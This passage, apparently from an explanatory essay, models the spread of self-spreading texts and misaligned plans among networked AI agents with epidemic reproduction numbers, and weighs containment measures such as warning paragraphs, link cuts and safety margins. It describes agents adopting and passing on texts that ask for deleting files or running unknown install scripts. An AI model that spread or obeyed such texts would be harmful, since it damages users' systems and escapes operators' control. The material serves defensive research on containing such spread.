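An error in the overall scale doesn't change the ranking either, but it can greatly change the size of the cut needed. Suppose agents make 30% more contacts than the analyst thought, so every entry is 30% higher. The percentages from the eigenvectors stay the same, but the cut needed among networked agents rises from 20% to 89%, and no cut among tool agents alone is enough.

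The highest-ranked measure may not be the best choice, because a 1% cut in one link may sacrifice far more useful work than a 1% cut in another. If networked agents do most of their useful work by messaging one another, restricting what they accept from tool agents may sacrifice less than restricting those messages. An operator can account for this by dividing the effect of each 1% cut by the useful work it sacrifices.

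Early results for one type can mislead an operator who wants to know whether a measure worked. In the example, 10 networked carriers and 100 tool carriers lead to about 63 networked carriers and 49 tool carriers in the next generation, so the number of tool carriers roughly halves even though ρ(K) is above one. *Distributed Reproduction Numbers of Networked Epidemics* (She, Paré and Hale, 2023) simulated an infection in ten linked communities and found that cases were falling in most of them while the reproduction number for the whole network was still above one.

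### A short warning

Adding a warning paragraph to the file that each agent loads at every start may be both the simplest and the most effective measure tested in experiments on AI agents so far. Papadopoulos and colleagues used such a paragraph to warn agents about "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves", then exposed them to self-spreading texts that also asked for an action, such as deleting files or running an unknown installation script. The warning made the agents almost completely immune.

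Other changes to the agents' circumstances helped less. Giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread of the texts, mostly because carriers got distracted and forgot to pass them on. Giving an agent a strong personality, such as a pirate's, did not protect it.

A warning that works reduces the matrix row for the agents that receive it almost to zero. It can also shorten the time other agents remain carriers, since warned agents often talked carriers out of the idea. Suppose a carrier has a 10% chance of stopping after each meeting, and so has ten meetings on average, and converts 12% of the agents it meets. R0 is then 1.2. If 10% of agents have the warning and never adopt the idea, R0 falls to 1.08. If half of the meetings with warned agents also make the carrier drop the idea, it has only about 6.9 meetings on average and R0 falls to 0.74.

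The tests made it easy for the warning to work, however, because the texts contained explicit requests to copy them, which is what the warning described. A misaligned plan in an unfinished task contains no such request, so a warned agent might still continue the task. Most agents also had little earlier context, so the tests do not show whether a warning still works after weeks of other instructions and notes.

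Resistance may also make agents less useful. The cured carrier that wrote rules for itself included "Prefer skepticism over efficiency" among them. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, a 2025 study that Papadopoulos and colleagues cite, traced a malicious instruction through a group of agents running a simulated chemical plant and found a trade-off between security and the agents' ability to collaborate.

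### When reliable answers need too many links

Niu and colleagues prove that rearranging links cannot always resolve this conflict. In their model, each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer to a question and one answer from each neighbour. Every answer is independent and has the same chance of being right. More neighbours therefore make the vote more reliable, but they also give a false claim more paths to spread along.

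In their example, 32 agents each answer correctly 65% of the time. The majority is right 88.7% of the time with 15 answers and 90.1% with 17. A target of 90% therefore requires every agent to have at least 16 neighbours, whose answers together with its own make 17.

The largest eigenvalue of a network with two-way links is never below its average number of links, so here it is at least 16. If a carrier exposes each neighbour 0.12 times on average and an exposed agent adopts the claim with probability q, then

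R0 ≥ q × 0.12 × 16 = 1.92q

Once q reaches about 0.52, every network that meets the reliability target is at or above the threshold. For lower values of q, some or all of these networks are safe:

| Adoption probability | Sufficiently reliable networks with R0 below one |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | All |
| 1/3 | Those with a largest eigenvalue below 25, for example with 16 to 24 links per agent |
| 2/3 | None |

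Making the agents more accurate can remove the conflict. If individual answers were right 75% of the time, 7 answers would be enough for 90% reliability, so each agent would need only 6 neighbours. R0 could then be as low as 0.48, even with an adoption probability of 2/3. The operator could also limit how much each agent writes in total instead of how much it sends along each link. Adding links would then leave R0 unchanged, as shown earlier, although each neighbour would receive less.

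Copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors. If the correctness of any two answers had a correlation of 0.1, a majority would be right only about 84% of the time, even with an unlimited number of answers. Adding links would then increase the spread without ever reaching the target.

The theorem also models an agent in two different ways. For the reliability target, it assumes that the agent weighs 17 answers equally, but for the spread of the claim, it assumes that the agent adopts what a single neighbour says with a fixed probability, however many others disagree. An agent that took a majority vote would usually ignore one false claim. The theorem therefore shows that reliability and containment can conflict, but the limit of 0.52 does not apply to real agents.

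### How far below one to aim

An operator should aim for an R0 well below one. For identical agents, the expected total number of carriers starting from one is 1/(1 − R0), as given earlier. Keeping that total to five requires an R0 of at most 0.8, and keeping it to two requires at most 0.5. Behaviour that does serious damage in every case justifies a lower target.

The margin also has to cover errors in K. *Bounds on $R_0$ and final epidemic size* (Bizzotto, Ball and Britton, 2026) explains that if the operator knows only how many agents each type of carrier converts in total, R0 can lie anywhere between the smallest and largest of these totals. That range is 1.00 to 1.15 for networked and tool agents, and 0.9 to 2.1 for coordinators and workers. In the second case, an operator who doesn't know who converts whom would have to cut what coordinators pass on by more than 52% to be sure of being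 below the threshold, whereas one who knows the whole matrix would only have to cut every entry by 17%.

With measured entries, the operator can use the top of the confidence interval instead of the best estimate. In the proposed experiment with 200 runs of each kind, ρ(K) was 1.2 with an interval of 1.02 to 1.38. The operator may also want to allow for agents adapting to a safeguard, which in an earlier example raised every entry by 60%. The cuts then add up quickly:

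| Goal | Cut in every entry |
|---|---|
| Bring the best estimate, 1.2, to one | 17% |
| Bring the top of the interval, 1.38, to one | 28% |
| Keep it at one even if all entries later rise by 60% | 55% |
| Keep it at 0.8 even if all entries later rise by 60% | 64% |

At a reproduction number of 0.8, the average outbreak has five cases if it starts with the usual mix of carriers, but about eight if it starts with a coordinator. Protecting coordinators first would reduce this difference.

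If carriers reinforce one another, reducing R0 below one may not end an outbreak that has already spread. In *The minimum effort required to eradicate infections in models with backward bifurcation*, Safan, Heesterbeek and Dietz (2006) derived the minimum effort needed to eradicate the infection in one such model, where people become more susceptible after their first infection. In the earlier example of reinforcement among agents, R0 had to fall below 0.75. Reducing it from 1.1 to 0.75 requires a 32% cut, compared with 9% to reach one.

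Matsuoka then adds controls to the example with networked and tool agents. The controls are isolating messages, quarantining imported material, preventing agents from changing their stored state and removing carriers faster. Together they lower the four entries by 53% to 82%, and ρ(K) falls to 0.381. One networked carrier then leads to about 1.7 cases in total, including itself. Matsuoka chose these numbers as an illustration, so they are not evidence that such measures would achieve this in practice.

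Keeping R0 far below 1 may not be possible if agents need one another's answers. In the example by Niu and colleagues with an adoption probability of 1/3, each link adds 0.04 to R0 when all agents have the same number of links. Keeping R0 at or below 0.8 narrows the choice from 16–24 links per agent to 16–20. A target of 0.6 rules out every sufficiently reliable network, since 16 links give 0.64. Even at 0.64, the simulations described earlier produced an occasional outbreak. An operator who found that risk too high would have to make the agents more accurate or less willing to adopt the claim, or accept less reliable answers.
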